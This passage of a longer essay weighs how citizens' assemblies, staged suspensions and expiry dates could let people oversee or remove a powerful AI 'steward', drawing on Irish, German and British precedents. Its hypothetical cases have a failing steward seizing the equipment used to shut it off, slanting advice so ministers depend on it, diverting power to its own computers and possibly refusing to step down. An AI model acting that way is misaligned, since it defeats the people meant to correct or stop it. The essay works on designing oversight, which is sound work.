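
### Assemblies on AI

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want a citizens' assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI, the most capable systems. With Andrew Sorota, they had already made a general case for choosing citizens at random to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Their newer proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), followed a September 2026 call for slower progress from Anthropic's chief executive. The head of OpenAI endorsed that call within hours.

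Landemore and Tang argue that such agreement won't end the race, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants to slow down first. They compare the problem to a stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in place, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter would rather share the stag and settles for the hare only if he doubts the others will stay, so the hunters need assurance more than coercion.

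For AI, that assurance would require inspections and an observer every side trusts. Evaluators hired by the labs, using risk thresholds the labs set, could not reassure a rival government. For the observer's role, Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments.

The month before, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had described a wider process for deciding what AI is for. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult the public around the world and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could ratify, amend or replace the draft. The United Nations would be the natural convener of the global assembly. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the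 assembly's text would not be enforceable in court, but governments and campaigners could cite it. Landemore also expects countries that refuse to take part to lose out on joint safety research and preferential chip supplies.

An assembly with that kind of force would be too weak to make the final decision to remove a steward, but it could still be useful as a witness. If the night watchman's founders required a consensus of the major powers, each power might suspect the others of inventing a fault. Findings from an assembly that none of them controlled would be harder to dismiss.

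Deliberative exercises on AI have so far produced more evidence that large groups can deliberate than of how their opinions change. In Taiwan, fraudsters were using AI-generated advertisements that impersonated Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to Tang, the government texted 200,000 random numbers, thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery chose 447 of them. They met in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. They recommended labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and slowing down services that did not comply.

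Eighty-five per cent of the members agreed, a law passed with support from several parties, and impersonation advertisements had fallen by 94 per cent by 2025. Tang, who was in government at the time of the project, gives the final level of agreement but not the starting one. The fall in scams is a good sign for the law, but it doesn't measure how many people changed their minds because of the discussion.

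Meta has run larger forums. Landemore reports that in 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality, and that two forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each had more than 1,000 participants. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of its users in a single week how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. The users did not deliberate with one another, so the interviews could not show how discussion would have changed their answers.

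Ordinary polls suggest what opinions an American assembly on AI would start with. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Some of that spread comes from the wording of the questions, which would also affect the answers an assembly gave.

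### Where an assembly can go wrong

The people who write a ballot question can influence the result. The Irish assembly first voted on whether to keep the article "in full", so members who wanted a small amendment voted with those who wanted complete repeal. Later ballots separated the two groups. If members first voted only on whether to keep a steward exactly as it was, a large majority for change might include many people who wanted a minor correction. Drafters should list the remedies separately and let members add another.

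A government can also choose an assembly's topic to avoid making a decision. In The Journal's report on the assembly's vote, a leading campaigner for repeal accused the government of setting up the assembly "cynically" to avoid making difficult decisions itself. A government that depended on its steward could do the same by sending every complaint to an assembly with a narrow question and a distant deadline. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* warns that an assembly might also settle a question too early. It gives the hypothetical example of a climate assembly in the early 1970s that treated climate change as a long-term problem, and whose verdict people kept citing after the evidence had changed. An assembly that clears a steward should therefore say what new evidence would reopen the case.

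The choice of experts is just as open to dispute. The Pro Life Campaign called the Irish assembly a "farce" that had given up even the pretence of balance, according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. The campaign had just lost the vote, which is a reason to check its complaint but not to ignore it. The problem is worse with a steward because most people who understand the system may work for its operator. Each side could choose some of the witnesses, and members could call others, including people with first-hand knowledge of the conditions, such as the Cumbrian farmers. If an AI system writes the briefings or summarises the discussion, its biases also need checking.

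Selection and dropout can both distort an assembly. In Taiwan, only a small fraction of those who received a message volunteered. An assembly drawn by lot from volunteers can match the population by age and region and still contain too many people with strong feelings about AI. Dropout can reverse a close result. If 52 of 100 members want to keep the steward and 48 want to remove it, a majority will favour removal once ten contented members stop attending. Organisers can reduce dropout by paying members and providing childcare, and they should record everyone's view at the start so that they can tell which views the dropouts held.

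Even if everyone selected attends, chance can still affect the vote. Suppose 55 per cent of the public would support an override after full hearings. A random assembly of 99 people would still vote against it about 16 per cent of the time, and one of 523 about 1 per cent of the time.

The wider public may also reject the verdict because it has not heard the evidence. Ireland dealt with this by holding a referendum. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation and should look instead at enduring publics, which shape how people act together over time. Parties, unions and churches outlast an assembly and can organise against its verdict. This is a good reason to let such groups give evidence and to publish the assembly members' reasons, but it doesn't make the groups better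 judges of a technical fault.

Time is the hardest problem to fix. If a failing steward has a 1 per cent chance each day of becoming impossible to correct, as in the earlier examples, the chance of still being able to correct it falls to 16 per cent after six months, roughly the length of the Irish assembly. By the time of a referendum 19 months after the first meeting, it is well under 1 per cent.

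Standing panels would be faster to convene than new ones. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes them for advanced AI, arguing that panels chosen by lot can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with the technology. Members would already know the procedure and the background, but lobbyists and the steward would have more time to build relationships with them. Replacing some members every few months would limit this.

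*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Diagnosing a technical incident needs speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secrecy. For emergencies, the paper suggests that an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do. This seems the best use of an assembly for most override rules. Citizens could decide in a calm period which failures justify suspending the steward, and technical teams could later determine whether one had occurred.

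### Whether the panic comes too

A critic might say that an assembly drawn at random from a frightened public will also be frightened, because its members will have read the same headlines as everyone else. After the hostage-taking at Love Canal, for example, a fair lottery in the neighbourhood would have produced an assembly of alarmed residents.

This is partly right, and it shows a weakness in the usual reply, which is that assemblies are diverse. A lottery produces mixed groups only if the public is divided. Suppose 85 per cent of people want the steward removed. If organisers fill groups of ten at random, about one group in five will have no member who wants to keep it, and more than half will have at most one. Many of these groups would look like the ones in Colorado, just when the protection is most needed.

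Organisers could spread the dissenters out, but an assembly of 99 would have only about 15 of them, or one or two per group. They could recruit more, but then the final vote would no longer represent the public. It might be better to assign each group someone to present the strongest case for keeping the steward, and to have members write down their view of the evidence before the discussion starts. When nearly everyone wants to keep the steward, the groups need someone to argue for removal instead.

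The charge is weaker when the members can get evidence the public lacks. At Love Canal, residents had no duty to hear out the governor's expert panel. Assembly members would have had to listen to the panel, question it and hear from its critics. Some might have remained just as afraid, but they would have based their verdict on more than what they had heard from neighbours and the press, which is the main thing an assembly can add.

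An assembly can therefore separate panic from a considered change of mind only about as well as the evidence it hears allows. Suppose members always follow that evidence, and it is correct in 80 per cent of cases, whether the steward is sound or failing. The assembly then passes 80 per cent of warranted overrides and 20 per cent of panicked ones, for a separating power of 4. The table also accounts for the 1 per cent daily risk that a failing steward becomes impossible to correct.

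| Time until the verdict | Separating power if the evidence is right 60% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 1.4 | 3.8 | 18 |
| 30 days | 1.1 | 3.0 | 14 |
| 90 days | 0.6 | 1.6 | 7.7 |
| 180 days | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

Giving an assembly 30 days instead of four is worthwhile if the extra time raises the accuracy of its evidence from 60 to 80 per cent. An assembly that holds hearings for six months and has 95 per cent accurate evidence tells panic from a considered change of mind about as well as one that takes a month and has 80 per cent accurate evidence, but it loses far more corrections.

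These inputs are invented, and the real assemblies don't provide measured values to replace them. America in One Room and the Irish assembly dealt largely with questions of value and policy, where no later discovery could show who had been right. Taiwan's members chose remedies for a fraud that everyone agreed was happening. None of these groups had to decide, during an emergency, whether a system that people depended on had failed. Members who did would be worrying about their families, new reports would contradict the briefing overnight, and some witnesses would be busy with the crisis.

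A country could test part of this process before an emergency. It could convene several assemblies on short notice and give each one the records of an automated system. Some of the systems would have failed, and others would have worked well despite a public scare. The organisers would remove the systems' names, release alarming news during the hearings, and count how often the assemblies voted against each kind of system. The results would give a first estimate of separating power, meaning how well assemblies tell the two kinds apart. However, members who knew it was an exercise would be less afraid than members who had just lived through a blackout.

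## Staging the decision: suspend first, settle later

A delay leaves the steward in power while people wait, and a careful assembly may reach its verdict too late. Both problems arise because one decision has to be both quick and thorough. A drafter can split it in two. A few people can quickly order an interim suspension, a short and reversible halt to some or all of the steward's powers. The decision to correct, replace or dissolve the steward comes later, under a more demanding procedure.

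The suspension doesn't have to tell panic from a considered change of mind. Even if every alarm triggers it, giving it a separating power of 1, it can still be useful if it does little harm to a sound steward and makes waiting safer when the steward is failing. In the earlier example, the 180-day assembly with 95 per cent accurate evidence had a separating power of only 3.1. If a suspension cuts the daily risk that a failing steward becomes impossible to correct from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the assembly's separating power rises to about 16.

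### Existing designs

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes three levels of halt for the automated systems that run power grids, buildings and traffic lights. A duty engineer can stop a system for up to four hours if there is immediate danger. A municipal controller can pause it for up to 72 hours if a measure of fairness, accessibility or service quality crosses an agreed limit. A civic board that includes community representatives can hold it for up to 30 days if the harm is serious, persistent or systemic.

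Each halt switches the system to a simpler fallback that engineers have already tested. Traffic lights, for example, go back to fixed timings with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. In a simulated power shortage, customers with medical or accessibility needs at first lost 5.6 times as much electricity, relative to their demand, as everyone else. The fallback lowered that ratio to 0.69 without increasing the total cut. But the data were synthetic, and the software triggered the override whenever a measurement crossed its limit, so the simulations tested the fallback but not whether frightened people would use it well.

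Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, plans for a project in which the US government itself builds artificial general intelligence. Any staff member who suspects an extreme and imminent danger could order a halt to a model's training. One designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever ordered the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would make the final decision. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to show the board evidence that resuming would not pose an intolerable risk.

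Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that someone could use this power for sabotage, but thinks that requiring senior approval after an hour reduces the risk. That seems reasonable for a training run, where an unnecessary halt mostly wastes time. But halting a steward that runs hospitals for an hour could kill people, so its rule should probably give the power to a small group of inspectors rather than to everyone who works with it.

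In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a staged procedure for a different kind of emergency, in which the government detains suspects after a terrorist attack. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and any further extension 80 per cent. At that last stage, the emergency would end even if legislators voted 79 to 21 to extend it. Ackerman expects the rising thresholds to make it easier for legislators to change course, because someone who has voted for the emergency twice can oppose another extension without looking weak on terrorism.

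If a drafter copied this directly, the suspension would be the emergency measure, and 21 per cent of legislators could eventually reinstate the steward while investigators were still unsure about it. That makes sense only if a long suspension is more dangerous than the steward. Ackerman also describes a Roman precedent that is easier to borrow. A consul could appoint a dictator for up to six months but could never appoint himself, so he had little reason to exaggerate a crisis. Officials who can suspend a steward should likewise be barred from taking over its powers.

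Some countries amend their constitutions in two stages. Sweden's parliament must pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between. Finland's parliament can approve an amendment by a simple majority before an election, but the new parliament must then pass it by a two-thirds majority. This gives voters a chance to replace the legislators who made the first decision, although the election will also be about other issues, such as taxes and schools. The old constitution stays in force until the process is complete, so the procedure suits the final decision on a steward only if a suspension is already limiting the damage.

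Finland also has a fast route. If five-sixths of the votes cast declare an amendment urgent, parliament can pass it by two-thirds without waiting for an election. But shared alarm can easily produce such a majority, as it did in the US Congress in September 2001, so the fast route would be easiest to use during a scare. Suspending first removes the need for a fast route, because the suspension deals with the urgent part of the problem separately.

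### Germany's nuclear moratorium

Germany used something close to this sequence in 2011. In 2000, its government and the power companies had agreed to limit how long nuclear reactors could run. Angela Merkel's government extended those limits in 2010. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

Four days later, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on the extension. It also had the seven oldest reactors shut down for the same period. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service. According to Info Berlin (2011), a French-language newsletter, the government asked its Reactor Safety Commission to examine how all 17 German reactors would withstand exceptional events, and also set up an ethics commission.

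The safety commission reported in May that German reactors had better protection against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had, though some older ones had little protection against a plane crash. The Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply had 17 members, including a bishop, a cardinal, a sociologist and a trade union leader. DW's *Ethical question* (2011) reported that the ethics commission heard about 30 experts in a day-long session broadcast live on television. Its report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), came out after eight weeks and recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade because less risky alternatives were available.

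On 30 June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to exit nuclear power by the end of 2022. The eight reactors already out of service never restarted. The last three of the remaining reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the closures after Fukushima cost between 3 and 8 billion euros a year. Most of that came from deaths caused by air pollution, since coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. They concluded that the benefits could exceed the costs only for someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident. This is strong evidence against the policy for anyone who compares risks in this way, but weaker for people who think no society should accept even a small chance of an uncontrollable catastrophe,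 a view the ethics commission also considered.

People still dispute whether the review corrected a panic or merely ratified one. The argument that it ratified one starts with the commission's task. DW said the commission was to discuss how long Germany needed to become nuclear-free, and the American-German Institute's *A Country Full of Energy* says it studied whether the exit could go faster. The commission describes its mandate more broadly, but it acknowledges considerable time pressure and says many people were no longer asking whether to leave nuclear power but when. The engineers' review had not found that German reactors shared Fukushima's weaknesses. An important state election was also due on 27 March, so political calculation may have driven the first shutdowns as much as fear did.

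On the other side, German opposition to nuclear power was decades old. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2011), a political foundation, listed objections that did not depend on Fukushima, including the failure to find a permanent store for nuclear waste and doubts about the regulator's independence. The 2011 law largely returned to the 2000 policy, so the 2010 extension may have been the real departure. Members of the ethics commission who disagreed about how to judge nuclear risk still agreed on the exit. Merkel still defended the decision in her memoirs 13 years later. Friedrich Merz, a later chancellor, has called it a mistake. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59 per cent of Germans thought the exit was wrong, though by then they had lived through a gas shortage that nobody had expected in 2011.

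Germany's nuclear exit may well have been a considered decision, but if so, it was mostly because Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades. The three months of review added little, since nobody had asked the ethics commission to make the case for restarting the eight reactors. A staged rule should require its investigators to present the best case for restoring the steward as well as for removing it.

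### One staged rule and three cases

The following rule combines parts of these designs.

| Stage | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Any two of nine inspectors | Up to 3 days |
| Suspension | Legislature, by simple majority | Up to day 30 |
| Renewal | Legislature, by 60 per cent | 30 days at a time |
| Final decision | Legislature, by simple majority to correct the steward and 60 per cent to replace or dissolve it | Until a later decision changes it |

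A tested backup runs the suspended functions. Two separate teams investigate the alleged fault, and the legislature can make its final decision as soon as both have reported. If the suspension isn't renewed, the steward gets its powers back.

To compare this rule with an identical one that has no suspension, suppose that dissolving a sound steward does 100 units of harm and losing the ability to correct a failing one does 2,000, which keeps the earlier ratio of 1 to 20. Suppose also that suspension does 1 unit of harm per day and makes a failing steward 90% less likely to become impossible to correct on any given day.

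**An unfounded scare.** A leaked document seems to show that the steward has been falsifying hospital records. Two inspectors halt its work on records, and the legislature extends the suspension. On day 10 both teams report that the document is a forgery. Some people don't believe them, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the legislature dissolves the steward anyway.

In a fast failure, the steward starts taking control of the equipment that people would use to switch it off. Each day it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming impossible to correct, or 1 per cent if it is suspended. The fault is easy to see, so both teams confirm it on day 4 and the legislature replaces the steward the same day.

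In the slow-failure case, the steward has been slanting its advice to ministers so that they rely on it more. Suspension cuts the daily risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the teams need 90 days to find out what the steward has been doing, so the suspension has to pass two renewal votes.

| Case | Expected harm without suspension | Expected harm with suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Unfounded scare | 20 | 30 |
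| Fast failure | 688 | 83 |
| Slow failure, both renewals pass | 1,191 | 262 |
| Slow failure, first renewal fails | 1,191 | 968 |

The suspension adds 10 units of harm in the scare and prevents about 605 in the fast failure, so it would be worth having even with 60 such scares for every fast failure.

The slow failure is the hardest case for this rule. On day 30 the teams are still undecided, and renewing the suspension takes 60 votes out of 100. If each legislator again has an independent 60 per cent chance of supporting renewal, it passes only 54 per cent of the time. When it fails, the steward returns to full power for the 60 days that the teams still need, and most of the benefit of the suspension is lost. Letting a simple majority renew would raise the chance of passage to about 97 per cent, but a narrow majority that disliked a sound steward could then keep it suspended for as long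 as the investigation lasted.

None of this helps if nobody notices the slow failure. A staged rule starts only when someone raises an alarm, whereas an expiry date would force people to review the steward even if nobody was worried.

### Harm from the suspension itself

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a suspension does little harm. If a suspension did 50 units of harm a day instead of 1, it would add 500 units of harm in the scare and prevent only about 409 in the fast failure. Suspension would then be worthwhile only if fast failures were more common than scares.

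Stopping a system safely can also take more knowledge than noticing that something is wrong with it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts how a parked oil train destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. The train stood on a slope, held by its air brakes and too few hand brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. The people who shut down the locomotive had not provided for its second function, supplying the brakes, and a steward that had run a country's services for 20 years might have hundreds of such functions.

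*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses human dependence as one reason a simple off switch may not be enough. Staff who have not run a hospital's rota or a power grid for years will have forgotten how. The backup therefore has to take over regularly for a day or two, in calm periods, while the steward can still step in. These drills would be expensive, but they would also show how much a real suspension would cost, and the whole calculation depends on that figure.

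### Processes that continue after the halt

A suspension may also stop the steward without stopping what it has started. Perez lists six places where people can interrupt an AI agent, from the model itself to its power supply, and finds that interrupting it at any of them doesn't undo messages already sent or payments already made. The program that carries out a model's instructions may keep running after the model stops. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI that allocates electricity diverts power to its own computers and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. After people halt the AI, the water takes days to return.

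Inspectors should therefore be able to see a current list of the steward's pending orders, contracts and instructions to other systems, and to cancel them along with its powers. The operator should keep a copy of that list where the steward cannot change it. Even a complete list would not cover people who keep acting on the steward's advice. In the slow failure, ministers would still believe what it had told them, so the investigators would need to tell them early which advice was in doubt.

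### A suspension that settles the question

Germany's temporary shutdown became an argument for a permanent one. The ethics commission reasoned that because the country was managing without the idle reactors, it could replace their 8.5 gigawatts for good. The shutdown was fair evidence about the spring of 2011, and the commission added that other sources would have to cover summer and winter peaks in demand. The same reasoning could badly mislead people about the night watchman. Three peaceful months without it would prove little, because governments take longer than that to rearm.

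A suspension can also make the steward harder to restore, whatever the investigators find. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Similarly, during a long suspension, the steward's engineers could take other jobs, and the agencies it served could sign contracts with its competitors.

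A suspension of two AI models in June 2026 ended better. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The suspension was short because there was a specific fault to fix. Anthropic disputed the order but also trained a filter to block the bypass, and full access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

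Perez recommends that every emergency stop order give its reasons, expire unless officials show again that it is necessary, and state the conditions for resuming and who certifies them. The steward's operator should also get a hearing within the first few days, after the halt but before the legislature's first vote. This would protect the operator without slowing the inspectors. German courts ruled in 2013 that the authorities had shut down the Biblis nuclear plant unlawfully during the moratorium, partly because they had not properly heard its operator first. By then the plant had been permanently closed for nearly two years.

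If halting the AI is easy, people may also be tempted to do it too often. Ackerman considers the same objection to emergency powers, that officials will invoke them in moderate crises because they are available. Requiring new evidence to repeat a halt over the same allegation would limit this.

### Freezing only irreversible actions

A narrower option is to let the steward keep working but block any action that people could not later undo. It could still schedule operations and balance the power grid, but it could not delete records, alter its own software, build a successor, acquire more computing power or sign a 30-year contract. These limits would make it harder for a failing steward to entrench itself, while doing little to hinder a sound one.

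This could help with the slow failure in the worked example. Suppose that when the 60 per cent renewal fails on day 30, a simple majority can still impose a freeze. If the freeze halves the daily risk to 0.5 per cent and causes 0.1 units of harm a day, the expected harm falls from 968 to 599. That is still more than double the harm under a full suspension, but the freeze would be much easier to get through a divided legislature.

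Suspending first works less well when the steward's job requires irreversible action. The night watchman deters an invasion by being ready to destroy the invader's weapons, so a government that wanted to invade would have a strong reason to call for a freeze. The night watchman's protective duties would need an exemption, perhaps with human approval for each use of force. Refusing to act can also be irreversible, as when a health system postpones an urgent operation. And steps that people could undo individually may add up to an irreversible change. If a steward took over one more routine decision each week, no single step would break a rule, but after ten years nobody else might know how to make those decisions.

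Drafters should set some limits on totals, such as the number of functions the steward can take over during a freeze, as well as on single actions. They should also list the frozen actions in advance and let inspectors add to the list for a few days at a time. If the steward had to decide which of its actions were irreversible, the freeze would depend on the judgment that people had just begun to doubt.

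## Setting an expiry date and a default

The filters described so far apply only when someone proposes an override. An expiry date, or sunset clause, instead requires a decision by a date set in advance. The drafter must also choose a default, which is what happens if the deciding body doesn't reach a decision.

### Two opposite sunsets

A mandate sunset ends the steward's authority on a fixed date unless people renew it. An override sunset ends a suspension or ban on a fixed date, and puts the steward back to work, unless people confirm the override. The steward's supporters therefore have to win a vote to extend its mandate, while its opponents have to win one to extend an override.

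Suppose a legislature of 100 needs 67 votes for any decision about the steward, and 34 members boycott all such votes because of an unrelated quarrel. The remaining 66 can neither end a permanent mandate nor renew one that expires this year, so the same boycott keeps the steward in the first case and removes it in the second.

The default can also decide the result when everyone votes.

| Members who want to keep the steward | Permanent mandate, 67 votes to end it | Expiring mandate, 67 votes to renew it |
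|---|---|---|
| 70 | Stays | Stays |
| 60 | Stays | Goes |
| 40 | Stays | Goes |
| 30 | Goes | Goes |

An override sunset that needs 67 votes to confirm a suspension gives the same results as the permanent mandate. Under simple majority rule, the default should in theory matter only when members tie or fail to vote, but it matters more in practice because passing anything through a legislature takes a lot of work. Gersen (2007) observes in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their defaults, and that this work makes the difference large. He recounts the argument of Elbridge Gerry, a member of the first US Congress, that without a sunset the president or a single house could block a repeal. With a sunset, either can block a renewal instead. A ten-year US ban on certain assault weapons expired this way in 2004, without its opponents having to win a repeal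 vote.

An expiry date on an override works only if the steward can come back. It suits a suspension, such as the one in the staged rule, but not a dissolution, which a passed deadline does not reverse. If the steward's mandate also has an expiry date, the rule should state that the end of a suspension does not revive a mandate that expired in the meantime.

### A ban with conditions and no date

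In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The text, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, would keep the ban in place until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". In the organisers' polling, 64 per cent agreed and 5 per cent supported the status quo, according to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

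Unlike an override with an expiry date, which lapses unless it is renewed, the ban continues until its opponents meet both conditions. Either a large group of unconvinced scientists or an unwilling public can therefore keep it in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, turns the idea into a draft treaty. The treaty would restrict AI training and research until the danger has passed, potentially for decades.

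Using conditions instead of a date makes sense because nobody knows how long the safety research will take, and a developer facing a five-year ban could wait it out. But without a date, nobody has to check whether the conditions have been met, and people can argue about what counts as "broad" or "strong". Britain's sheep controls lasted 26 years partly because officials never had to justify continuing them. A regular public report on both conditions would reduce that risk without ending the ban automatically.

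The Statement also covers only the decision to begin. If scientists agreed that a steward was safe but changed their minds ten years later, nothing in the text would withdraw the permission. An expiry date on the mandate would make the steward's supporters prove their case again.

### The Roman dictator

Rome's dictators are the usual example of great power with a time limit. In the classic story, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) compares Roman dictators with a superintelligent authority that needs periodic reauthorisation.

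The six-month limit may have constrained Roman dictators less than people suppose. The ancient historians Livy and Dionysius mention it, but a 2022 review of recent scholarship in Bryn Mawr Classical Review refers to the "supposed" six-month term, and some recorded dictatorships do not fit it. Custom required a dictator to resign once his task was finished, and most did so quickly. The office then fell out of use for more than a century. Sulla revived it in 82 BC with the support of an army and held it for about three years. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC.

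Rost argues that the early Roman dictators gave up power because they were not vastly more capable than other Romans, belonged to a community that expected them to resign, and would have suffered for refusing. A superintelligent steward might meet none of these conditions. With an expiry date, everyone knows when the steward's authority ends, but people still need a way to make it stop.

### Twenty-five years of a temporary law

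On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974*. It let the police hold suspects for up to seven days and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. These powers would expire after six months unless ministers made an order continuing them and both Houses of Parliament approved it.

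Parliament kept the powers in force by passing replacement Acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989. According to WordDisk's *Prevention of Terrorism Act (Northern Ireland)*, the first three Acts also had a final expiry date that annual renewal could not extend, but the 1989 Act did not. Parliament made the main provisions permanent in 2000.

Many of the renewals involved little review. *Prevention of Terrorism* (1977), Hansard's official record of that year's debate, records the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, joking at the start that nobody interested seemed to be present. He later asked opponents of renewal how they would feel if they let the powers lapse and bombs went off two days later. William Whitelaw, speaking for the opposition, hoped that anyone firmly against terrorism would vote to renew, and feared that a formal inquiry would weaken the government's resolve. The order passed by 140 votes to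 15.

Rees's argument applies to any renewal decision where one mistake draws more blame than the other. A minister who lets a useful power lapse may face public fury, while one who renews a useless power will probably get little criticism. Renewal was therefore the politically safe choice, even though the law's default was expiry. Ministers could easily end up renewing a steward's mandate for fear of the same blame, since none would want to have voted against renewal the week before a blackout.

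Parliament sometimes did better. In 1979 it debated renewal alongside an independent review by Lord Shackleton, although his terms of reference began by accepting the continued need for the legislation. In 1998 the government dropped the power to exclude people, 11 years after an official reviewer who called it "draconian" had recommended removing it. Hansard (1998) records that 248 exclusion orders were in force in 1982 and that none remained.

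Dropping that power led to a mistake. Earlier renewal orders had covered "parts I to V" of the Act. The 1998 order listed the remaining parts separately and accidentally left out two, one of which contained the offence of possessing articles for suspected terrorist purposes. The 1999 order repeated the error. Parliament approved both orders, and ministers, MPs and lawyers all missed the omission until a law journal pointed it out that May, as the Home Secretary admitted in Hansard (1999). By then London's police had used one of the lapsed powers 86 times.

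Reviews of later anti-terrorism laws were often just as thin. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) reports that 13 MPs attended a 2006 debate on renewing control orders, which restricted the movements of suspects. In 2016 a committee spent 32 minutes on the measures that replaced them. The government had published the statistics an hour and a half before the meeting, and gave members no information on whether the measures worked. But the House of Lords came within eight votes of rejecting a renewal in 2010, and that vote would not have been held if the law had been permanent.

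Legal scholars disagree about whether sunset clauses are worth having. Gersen starts from Alexander Hamilton's defence of the two-year limit on American army funding. Hamilton thought the limit would make legislators reconsider the army regularly and give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Gersen points out that renewal debates may be less thorough than the original debate, and that temporary laws may be easier to pass. He still recommends them for newly recognised risks, because legislators will know more later. Kysar (2011) replies that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, agree with her about tax law but think the answer varies by field.

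The British record mostly supports Kysar. An expiry date put the question on the agenda every year, but it did not make anyone collect evidence or turn up. A drafter can add a separate requirement to collect evidence.

### Whether anyone could take over

A legislature will renew a steward's mandate whatever the evidence if nobody else can do the steward's work. Suppose a health system stops training planners when its steward takes over, and a tenth of the remaining planners leave each year. After ten years, 35 per cent are left, and after twenty, 12 per cent. If the mandate were due to expire in the twentieth year, the legislature would have to renew it because too few planners would be left to replace the steward.

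People might also need those skills at a time they did not choose. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an online essay from 2026, considers "handback", in which AIs return decisions to humans on their own initiative. The AIs might conclude that the handoff had been a mistake, or finish a limited task. They might need to become more capable to continue, but be unable to guarantee that they would stay trustworthy. They might even discover that their own values were flawed and be honest enough to act on it. The essay argues that handback is likely enough that people should not dismantle human decision-making institutions.

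A reader replied that keeping the institutions is not enough, because the people in them may lose the ability to do their jobs. Under a steward, officials would mostly review its proposals rather than find the options, choose under pressure and carry out the choice themselves. People learn to judge such work by doing it. The officials' reviews could still sound competent long after they had lost that skill, and the loss would be harder to notice under a successful steward because nothing would go wrong to expose it.

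This seems right, and it affects what drills should involve. Running the backup system for a day tests the equipment, but to keep the skill, some officials would have to make real decisions from start to finish, perhaps by running one district without the steward for a year at a time. That district would probably get worse service, so officials should have districts take turns and pay for the arrangement openly.

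In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when an AI becomes able to do them grave harm if it chose to. They hand over decisions when its judgment determines what happens, even if a human still formally approves it. His example of the second is a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

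People who have handed over only decisions can take them back at the expiry date, provided they still know how to make them. If they have also handed over trust, the expiry date works only if the steward agrees to step down. Kokotajlo expects powerful actors to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. If so, the first renewal should come early, before the steward can refuse to step down.

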